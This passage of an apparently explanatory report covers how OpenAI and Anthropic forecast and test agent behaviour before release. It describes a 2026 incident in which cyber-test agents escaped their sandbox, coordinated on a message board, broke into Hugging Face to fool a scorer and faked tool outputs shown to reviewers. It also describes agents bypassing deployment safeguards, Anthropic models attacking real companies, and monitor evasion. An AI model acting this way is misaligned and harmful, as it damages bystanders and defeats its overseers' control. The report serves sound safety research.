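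By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had reduced the median environment error to a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. For misaligned behavior it was 1.5, and several of those errors were too large to be chance. But the improvements changed the simulation so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened.

### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is much harder to copy for a coding agent, because a single reply can include hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, databases and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding all of these as they were at the time is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the damage the forecast is meant to predict.

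OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes what the command would have returned. To test this, Williams and colleagues randomly sampled about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original runs. In the test, GPT-5.5 replaced it for the last turn, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

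A simulator that sees only the conversation has to make up most of the tool results it returns, so the researchers gave it four aids. It could return the recorded result from the original run whenever the new agent issued the same command. This also preserved temporary failures such as a brief service outage, which matter because unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehavior. The simulator also had a copy of the code from the date of the original run, including files not yet under version control, in a container where it could run commands that needed no network. It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, and it could query network services through read-only connections.

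The researchers then showed another instance of GPT-5.4 the same prefix followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the gains added up.

A score near 50% shows that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart, but not that the simulation was accurate. The simulator and the judge were the same model, and the researchers had tuned the instructions of both over eight rounds, so they may share blind spots. A wrong answer can also look natural. If the database agent from the shop example tried to delete the orders table, a simulator could report success where the real account would have lacked permission, and a judge reading the transcript would have no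 reason to object. The original run helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast is most needed.

Comparing rates of misbehavior is a more direct check. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 was both the original and the simulated agent, its simulated rates of misaligned behavior matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

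OpenAI has since used simulated tools for several releases. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted slightly more misaligned behavior than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its series, the simulation predicted more serious overreach, a class that includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size. That is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, although the forecast used some prefixes from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the old model's traffic.

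The September forecast for GPT-6 Astra was more favorable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks in simulation. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The difference is too large to be chance, but some of it could be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed. The monitor judges a run by the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

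In one of the flagged runs, a user asked Astra to deploy an urgent change from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version, and Astra altered the deployment script to make an exception. In another, the application rejected a request, and Astra made the change directly in the underlying database. Simulated tools can reject requests as the real ones would, so unlike an ungated log, this kind of test can show how an agent responds to a rejection.

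### Can the model tell?

Because almost everything in a simulated conversation is real, the model should have little reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

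| | Transcript judged to be a test | Model mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

(Scheming tests look for covert pursuit of the model's own goals, and reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored.)

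The judge recognized the traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column measures prompted awareness and the other two measure unprompted awareness, and the two kinds can give opposite results. The judge recognized every transcript from a test of how the model verifies long documents as a test, but the model never mentioned being tested. In a scenario about sabotaging a safety evaluation, the model mentioned a test in 43.68% of runs.

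The low figures for simulated conversations are encouraging but have two limitations. GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In an actual forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. The figures are also averages over all traffic, most of which is mundane, so they don't show that the model is equally unlikely to detect the simulation in the rare conversations where it could do something seriously wrong.

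In the simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Because the original runs came from a mixture of models, OpenAI considers the judge's choices between real and simulated endings more informative. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge only observes the run, whereas the acting model's suspicion could change its behavior. The mixture of models in the original runs also can't explain why Astra voiced suspicion more than three times as often as Sol on identical tasks.

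Two of OpenAI's results are more reassuring. Metagaming was almost equally common in the simulation and in production. Astra also still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had expressed suspicion. Neither result rules out the possibility that Astra had suspicions that did not appear in its reasoning.

### The restrictions already in the data

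For disallowed content, the forecast covers only what the model writes. OpenAI notes that other safeguards act on top of the model, and it expects real users to see less of this content than forecast. In that respect, the forecast is closer to an attempt rate than a harm rate. The prefixes also come from a product with its guardrails on, so the guardrails affect which conversations exist to sample. A user whose request was refused may have reworded it or given up, and the conversations don't show what an agent would have done with a permission it lacked.

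In the formula, loosening a restriction changes $D_{\text{new}}$, and the forecast still uses $D_{\text{old}}$. Suppose the shop's database agent has only ever had a read-only account. Every recorded prefix then shows an agent that can't delete anything, and a faithful simulator will refuse its deletions. Now suppose the company gives the next model write access in 1% of tasks, and in one of every 500 of those it deletes something it shouldn't. The harm rate would be

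$$0.01 \times 0.002 = 0.00002,$$

or two in every 100,000 tasks. The old conversations would have predicted zero, and a larger sample of them would still predict zero. The evaluator could edit the prefixes to include the write access, but would then be inventing the situations instead of sampling them.

Tightening a restriction is easier to study, as it was with replayed logs, because the evaluator can add the rule to the simulated environment and run the model again. The forecast would still miss any change in what users ask for once they learn of the rule.

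Like a small canary release, a simulation is likely to miss very rare failures because its sample is too small. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Unknown kinds of misbehavior must be more common to be detected. When Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4's real conversations and found nothing new, they could rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and that assumes the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that the audit can detect something new is calculator hacking, which it would have caught in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release.

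Evaluators could study rarer events by oversampling risky prefixes and then correcting for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions, but point out that it fails when a new ability creates risks that old conversations don't bring out. OpenAI faced this problem with a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI doesn't say whether those evaluations included a deployment simulation. Earlier models had tended to give up when they hit a restriction, so their conversations would have contained few examples of what a more persistent model does next.

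## OpenAI's cyber tests without safeguards and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production guardrails for the test and was relying on containment instead. It later tried to work out what the guardrails would have done.

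### What OpenAI removed and what it kept

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs. Its products have classifiers that block dangerous cyber work. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks but the classifiers blocked 95% of its solutions, it would score 3%, a poor measure of what an attacker could do with the model after getting past the classifiers. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it leaves the classifiers off to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities".

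Besides lacking the classifiers, the agents ran without production system prompts, such as the one that tells Codex to stay within bounds, and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky commands, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. They had short, generic prompts, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products offer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on these evaluations.

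OpenAI intended to keep these tests safe through containment. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. It could install software through an internal package server, which fetched packages from the internet. All the agents used this server, and until July many shared a login to it.

### From a missing file to a breach

The trouble began during training on May 8, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach without internet access. It spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to reach the internet through the package server, but failed. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By May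 26, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' traffic crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. OpenAI also blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

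Agents regained internet access on July 8 and had a new message board the same day. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 workers of a live Hugging Face service, took production credentials, and downloaded private code and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20 while investigating an alert about agents breaking into its research systems. It announced its role the next day.

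### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the evidence on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

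Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first account described them as hunting for the test's solutions. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a route other than the specified vulnerability. Of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' recorded runs. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or recorded runs for about 30. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this transcript check, so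 the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

The agents often recognized that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent considering it.

These findings have some weaknesses. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They had no time to check the motive labels in detail and couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticized these terms, and one argued against calling the investigation independent.

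### What the guarded product would not have shown

OpenAI's ordinary product would probably have refused these tasks at the start, which would have revealed little about what the model could do. Without safeguards, the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them against a company's live systems. OpenAI concluded that the skills seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". The incident also bears on a dispute about autonomy. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), OpenAI had argued in February that an earlier model didn't require certain safeguards because the model hadn't shown that it could operate independently for long periods. The models in the July incident reportedly operated independently for days.

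Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Participation in the message board also rose with the reasoning budget. The incident therefore shows what many agents with large reasoning budgets can do together, which may be well beyond what one agent could do in a customer's session.

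Switching off the safeguards did not by itself make the agents' misconduct visible. ExploitGym scores agents by counting flags, so an agent that worked out a flag by cheating would have received the same score as one that solved the task. Evidence of misconduct had been accumulating in the agents' written reasoning since May, but no monitor was checking that reasoning during these evaluations. OpenAI did not establish how often agents had probed forbidden infrastructure during training until it reviewed the records after the breach.

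### What OpenAI tested on its production guardrails

OpenAI's technical report has a section arguing that the guardrails it uses in production "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. It rests on three pieces of evidence:

| Guardrail | What OpenAI did | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Evaluated them on models' replies to ExploitGym tasks | They would have flagged the high-risk replies |
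| Codex harness and system prompt | Built a new test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym | The rate "can drop" to less than 1% of the rate with a generic prompt |
| Codex's automatic reviewer | Applied it to some of the recorded runs | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |

OpenAI calls the experiments behind the last two results preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs. It also describes the second result inconsistently. In this part of the report it credits the Codex harness, but in an earlier part and in its blog post it credits the ChatGPT harness with a drop of more than a hundredfold.

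The result for the classifiers is believable but not very informative, because every ExploitGym task asks for an attack on software. A classifier that blocks such work would flag an agent attacking its assigned target as well as one attacking Hugging Face. Leaving the classifiers on would have prevented much of the harm by preventing the test. Wijk and colleagues also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. It is less clear that the classifiers would have helped in May, when the task was to fill in a spreadsheet.

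The system prompt is more interesting because it lowers the attempt rate instead of blocking attempts. A large effect is plausible, since a single added sentence nearly eliminated cheating in Ghosh's experiment. But "can drop" may describe the best case, and OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. By late July it had locked away the internal model behind most of the attack, so the new test may have used a different one. Even a hundredfold cut would leave about seven of the 700 attackers if each agent had acted independently. They didn't, so the number could be much lower, but a single agent was enough to start the message board.

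The test of the automatic reviewer was a replay of a retry gate, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. The incident gives some indication, because OpenAI blocked several of the agents' routes on July 5 and 6, and by July 8 they had found another way out.

A reviewer also needs an accurate record of what the agent is doing. The agents developed a way to make one command appear in the transcript while another ran, and Wijk and colleagues found false tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but a reviewer that sees only the displayed command could still be misled. An alert reviewer might have caught the agents earlier, because setting up the trick required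 visible steps.

Accurate detection doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the agents. The June 27 alert led responders to the right evaluation and to the message board, but the run continued. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Whether that would have prevented the breach would have depended on how the team responded. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

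OpenAI's evidence suggests that the breach would probably have been detected with the guardrails on, but it doesn't establish how much harm they would have prevented. A contained rerun with the guardrails on would be a better test. Anthropic later replayed incidents of its own through production safeguards. The evidence also suggests that OpenAI removed more safeguards than it needed to. Testing hacking ability requires turning off classifiers that block hacking, but a monitor for attacks on anything except the assigned target can stay on. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

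### Restrictions and impossible tasks

The May cases are further examples of restrictions provoking misconduct. The agent with the spreadsheet began probing the package server because it couldn't open the files, and it might simply have downloaded them if it had had internet access. But internet access didn't always prevent misconduct. On May 13, an agent with access was looking for the same protein file as the agent that had left the first note. Access only changed where it looked for the file, and when its searches failed, it tried to get the file with a Hugging Face user's exposed token.

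Many of the July tasks were probably impossible for a different reason. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, which its makers had not intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The ratio between the two groups is

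$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47,$$

so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had. Part of the gap may exist simply because agents with easier tasks finished and left.

The requirement to use the specified vulnerability then left the agents with no honest way to succeed. They kept going after they had the flags because they falsely believed that a scorer enforced this requirement. Without that belief, they would probably have submitted the flags and stopped. That would still have been cheating, but they might have left Hugging Face alone.

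Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, because many models would have given up. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, and training had sometimes rewarded it for breaking out of its limits. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the model's training runs. Separating the effects of the training and the tasks would take a controlled experiment, such as running the same agents only on solvable tasks, but the outside investigators had no access to the model.

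Agents get stuck in production too, as the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the company's data. Evaluators can study how agents respond by including impossible tasks in a sandbox, provided the agent can report the problem and stop without penalty, and the containment holds.

### How far the setting differed from production

OpenAI writes that it was evaluating the models in settings "not reflective of OpenAI's production environments", which is accurate for the guardrails and prompts. OpenAI also says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was already available to customers. One Sol agent reproduced an attack and ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

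In its first disclosure, OpenAI described both models as having "reduced cyber refusals" for the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues specify that Sol's classifiers were off, but that it was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Sol's good behavior in the product therefore can't be explained by a lack of ability. Much of it may depend on the classifiers, the system prompt and the reviewer, so the preliminary tests of those guardrails matter more than OpenAI's brief account suggests.

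However, Sol's part in the incident is a poor measure of its propensity for such attacks. Sol agents made up about 5% of the attackers, but that share depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. They also joined a message board started by agents running the internal model and found stolen credentials and working methods there, so nobody knows how far Sol agents would have gone by themselves.

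"Production" also covers more than one setting. OpenAI recommends automatic review mode to Codex users, but they can choose the full-access configuration instead. The hundredfold drop was measured with a production harness and system prompt, so it may not apply to a company that builds its own agent on Sol and gives it a two-line prompt.

The contrast with production is irrelevant for the internal model because OpenAI's staff used it only for research. The research environment was where the model worked and where it could do damage, so the July runs showed directly that it was dangerous in the setting where it was used.

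## Anthropic's four evaluation incidents, replayed through production safeguards

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. Among 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed them on July 30. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other incidents as severe.

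Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran these tests without its production guardrails, but it has published much more about what the guardrails would have done. It applied the guardrails to recordings of the incidents, restarted models partway through the recordings with edited evidence, and built simulations of the incidents to test newer models.

### One setup and four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent is given a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a secret string, the flag. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, as the builder of all four environments. The models had their usual safety training but no classifiers or monitoring. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and were given no limits on where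 they could look for the flag. But the machines had an open internet connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The agents could therefore get out without exploiting an unknown vulnerability, as OpenAI's agents had done.

| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the agent did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag on its assigned target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
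| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a public software repository | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it prepared another package |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognized the company as real and stopped |
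| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its own target unreachable | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

The Opus 4.6 agent tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. This is a large part of why Anthropic considers the incident the least worrying of the four, though Anthropic has also studied this one the least.

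A working way to end the task might also have prevented the internal research model's attack. When Anthropic restarted that model from the point where its target had just shut down, and told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet it had found was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases. An agent in a product can normally report a problem to its user and stop, so a test that doesn't allow this measures behavior in a situation that developers can largely avoid in production.

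### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The agents had false information about the internet, and in their written reasoning they usually treated the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic also took some comfort that the internal research model, the most recent of the three models in that first account, had stopped once it recognized a real company.

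By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic now says its July conclusions about the models' beliefs were too strong, because they rested only on the models' own statements.

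The Mythos 5 run changed the diagnosis most. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is excusable, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt ruling out internet access and were answering a direct question. The change in the model's answers over time is harder to excuse. When Anthropic paused the recording at various points and asked the model whether the agent's actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging this peaked at about 88% shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package. By the 250th action, the share had fallen to about 15%, although the agent had seen much more evidence of the real internet.

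The model also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its answer would be a private note. Anthropic also looked for doubts in the model's internal activity, using tools that translate it into text. The resulting text suggested that the model may have registered the systems as real while writing that they were simulated, but such text can include false details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

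The internal research model's decision to stop turned out to be weak evidence of good behavior. Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognized the real company and let it take up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these reruns. The model might still have stopped later. If it had a separate 5.5% chance in every ten actions, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

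$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

The chance would be lower if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth. Either way, the July account inferred a propensity from just one run that happened to end well.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts more of the blame on the environment. Irregular's engineers picked a company name they believed was fictional, but it matched a real web domain. In a small fraction of runs, models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the real site. Irregular concludes that the episode shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behavior, because the site was so poorly secured that most advanced models could easily exploit it.

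That is a reasonable argument about capability, but poor security explains only why the attacks succeeded. A model's decision to attack a company outside its assigned network is a matter of propensity. Different customers' models made the same mistake, which supports Irregular's view better because it suggests that the setup would mislead many models. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of the three July incidents had its own. In its report, Irregular concentrates on the mistaken company name and doesn't discuss the malicious package, so it addresses little of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind.

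METR may be able to settle some of this. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but as of early December 2026 METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the incidents. Its other recent work on Anthropic is no substitute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own August report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on deeper access but studied how much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For now, the experiments on these incidents come from Anthropic, which made both the models and the safeguards.

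### Opus 4.7 and permission

When Anthropic paused the recording during the attack and asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that it was dealing with a real company and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. It usually explained that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organizers, since the site shared the target's name and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. But in reruns of key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorization in its reasoning unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

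To find out what would have stopped it, the researchers edited the recording, restarted the model and counted how often it acted against the real company:

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business that was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
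| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, as Anthropic had expected, because it confirmed something the model already treated as true. The notice cut the total by two-thirds and the more aggressive actions by nine-tenths. These percentages are consistent with 48 samples per condition. If that was the sample size, the true rate after the operator's message could still be as high as about 6%, and the experiment could have missed an effect of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction from the registration record. The effect of the two prohibitions is much too large to be chance.

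A test that never states permissions therefore can't separate what a model assumes it may do from whether it respects a limit it knows about. Most of Opus 4.7's 69% came from its assumption about what was allowed, so an evaluator who read the figure as willingness to defy an operator would have greatly overestimated that willingness. But if the test had included the operator's prohibition from the start, the evaluator might have recorded no attacks and never learned that the model treats a system it can reach as one it may attack.

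Both results matter in production, where instructions forbid a few things and don't mention most others. An engineer who asks the database agent to repair the orders table may not mention the customers table. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to treat anything the user hasn't authorized as forbidden, which is nearly the opposite of Opus 4.7's assumption. It makes sense to run the same task with the action allowed, forbidden and unmentioned, and to report the three rates separately.

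The real figure may be higher than 0% when an agent read the instruction long ago. The operator's message in the experiment was recent, but in the incident Opus 4.7 found the real company after about 1,800 actions. Anthropic tested the effect of delay on Mythos 5, using a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, 55% when one turn came in between, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

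This experiment probably exaggerates how quickly instructions become less effective. If the intervening turns came from the original recording, as seems likely, the model was reading a transcript in which it had already ignored the reminder. In a live run, it might have obeyed at once, leaving no violation in the transcript for it to repeat. That outcome isn't reliable, though, since the Replit agent ignored Lemkin's repeated instructions to freeze the code.

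### Mythos 5 and evidence that the target was real

Mythos 5 was unsure whether its surroundings were real, so Anthropic tested whether better evidence would change its behavior. Anthropic restarted it just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and added signs of the real internet, such as genuine certificate details. The share of responses in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real software repository or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

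Stronger statements did work. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The scope reminder also worked when it was recent. So Mythos 5 responded to explicit facts and instructions, but it did not treat a serious possibility of harming real people as a reason to stop. Real systems rarely come with a notice that they aren't replicas, so an agent in production usually has to act on the kind of indirect evidence that Mythos 5 set aside.

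The result also complicates using written reasoning to measure evaluation awareness. The model's statements about its situation changed dramatically while its actions hardly changed, so counting the statements would have been a poor way to predict its actions.

### Replaying the safeguards

Anthropic ran recordings of the three incidents it had studied in depth through several safeguards, including its cyber classifiers, which end a session when they detect hacking. It also tested Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, so it can alert staff but can't block anything.

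| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Actions that auto mode would have denied | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| What the model did after a denial, in limited reruns | Often tried something similar, and got another denial | Rarely continued the attack | Generally left the real company alone but kept exploring |
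| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged nothing | No result published |

The cyber classifiers gave the clearest result. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while reading the instructions for the exercise, so they would have stopped the runs before any agent did anything wrong. When Anthropic had them judge the agents' actions without the instructions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each recording, including many from before the agent reached the internet. A single flag ends a session, so replay is a sound way to predict what the classifiers would do. A customer would have found it very hard to carry out these attacks through Anthropic's products. But the result is also the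 least informative, because these classifiers, like OpenAI's, react to hacking of any kind. The replay therefore doesn't show that they can tell an attack on the assigned target from one on a bystander.

Auto mode lets a model try again after a denial, so a 66% denial rate for Mythos 5 doesn't mean it would have prevented 66% of the harm. To see what would follow a denial, Anthropic restarted the models from points where auto mode would have stepped in. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the denial, but it made only fairly simple changes, and auto mode denied those too. Anthropic expects auto mode would have broadly succeeded against it, but acknowledges that it didn't test enough to know how often the model would get through. The recorded run had nearly 1,900 actions, so even a small chance of success per attempt could have mattered.

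Auto mode would have allowed 93% of the actions in the internal research model's run. Anthropic suggests that the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. The classifier's design may also have contributed. It doesn't receive tool results, so it may have had little evidence that the target belonged to a real company. Like the agent, it had to rely on a user message that described an exercise.

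Auto mode's limit of twenty denials per session might have interrupted that run anyway. With denials spread evenly at 7% of actions, the twentieth would have come after about 290 actions, while the agent was still working properly on its assigned target. If the denials came mainly during the attack, the limit might have applied only after the damage. Anthropic doesn't report where in the recordings the denials fell, so the replay doesn't show how much harm auto mode would have prevented. The *AGENT-RISK* experiments had the same problem because their logs didn't record when harm occurred.

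The offline monitor's results depend heavily on whether it can read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor therefore treated the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But it would have missed the internal research model's incident without the reasoning, because nothing in that model's actions triggered a flag. The monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning eventually identified the harm. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

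Anthropic also reports that newer monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. The monitors, introduced at the end of August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), halt a run when an agent probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic gives no detection rates, and it already knew about the July incidents when it described the monitors, so success on those recordings is to be expected.

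Unlike these replays, a live run would give the agent the guardrails and the product's prompt from its first action, so its behavior might diverge from the recording long before the original incident began. The researchers could count the break-ins that still happened, rather than the actions a guardrail would have denied. They could also run the same task many times, including with models that had behaved well without guardrails, to find out whether denials provoke attacks that would not otherwise have occurred. To be safe, the test would need a convincing imitation of the internet, which is difficult to build.

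### Simulated replications

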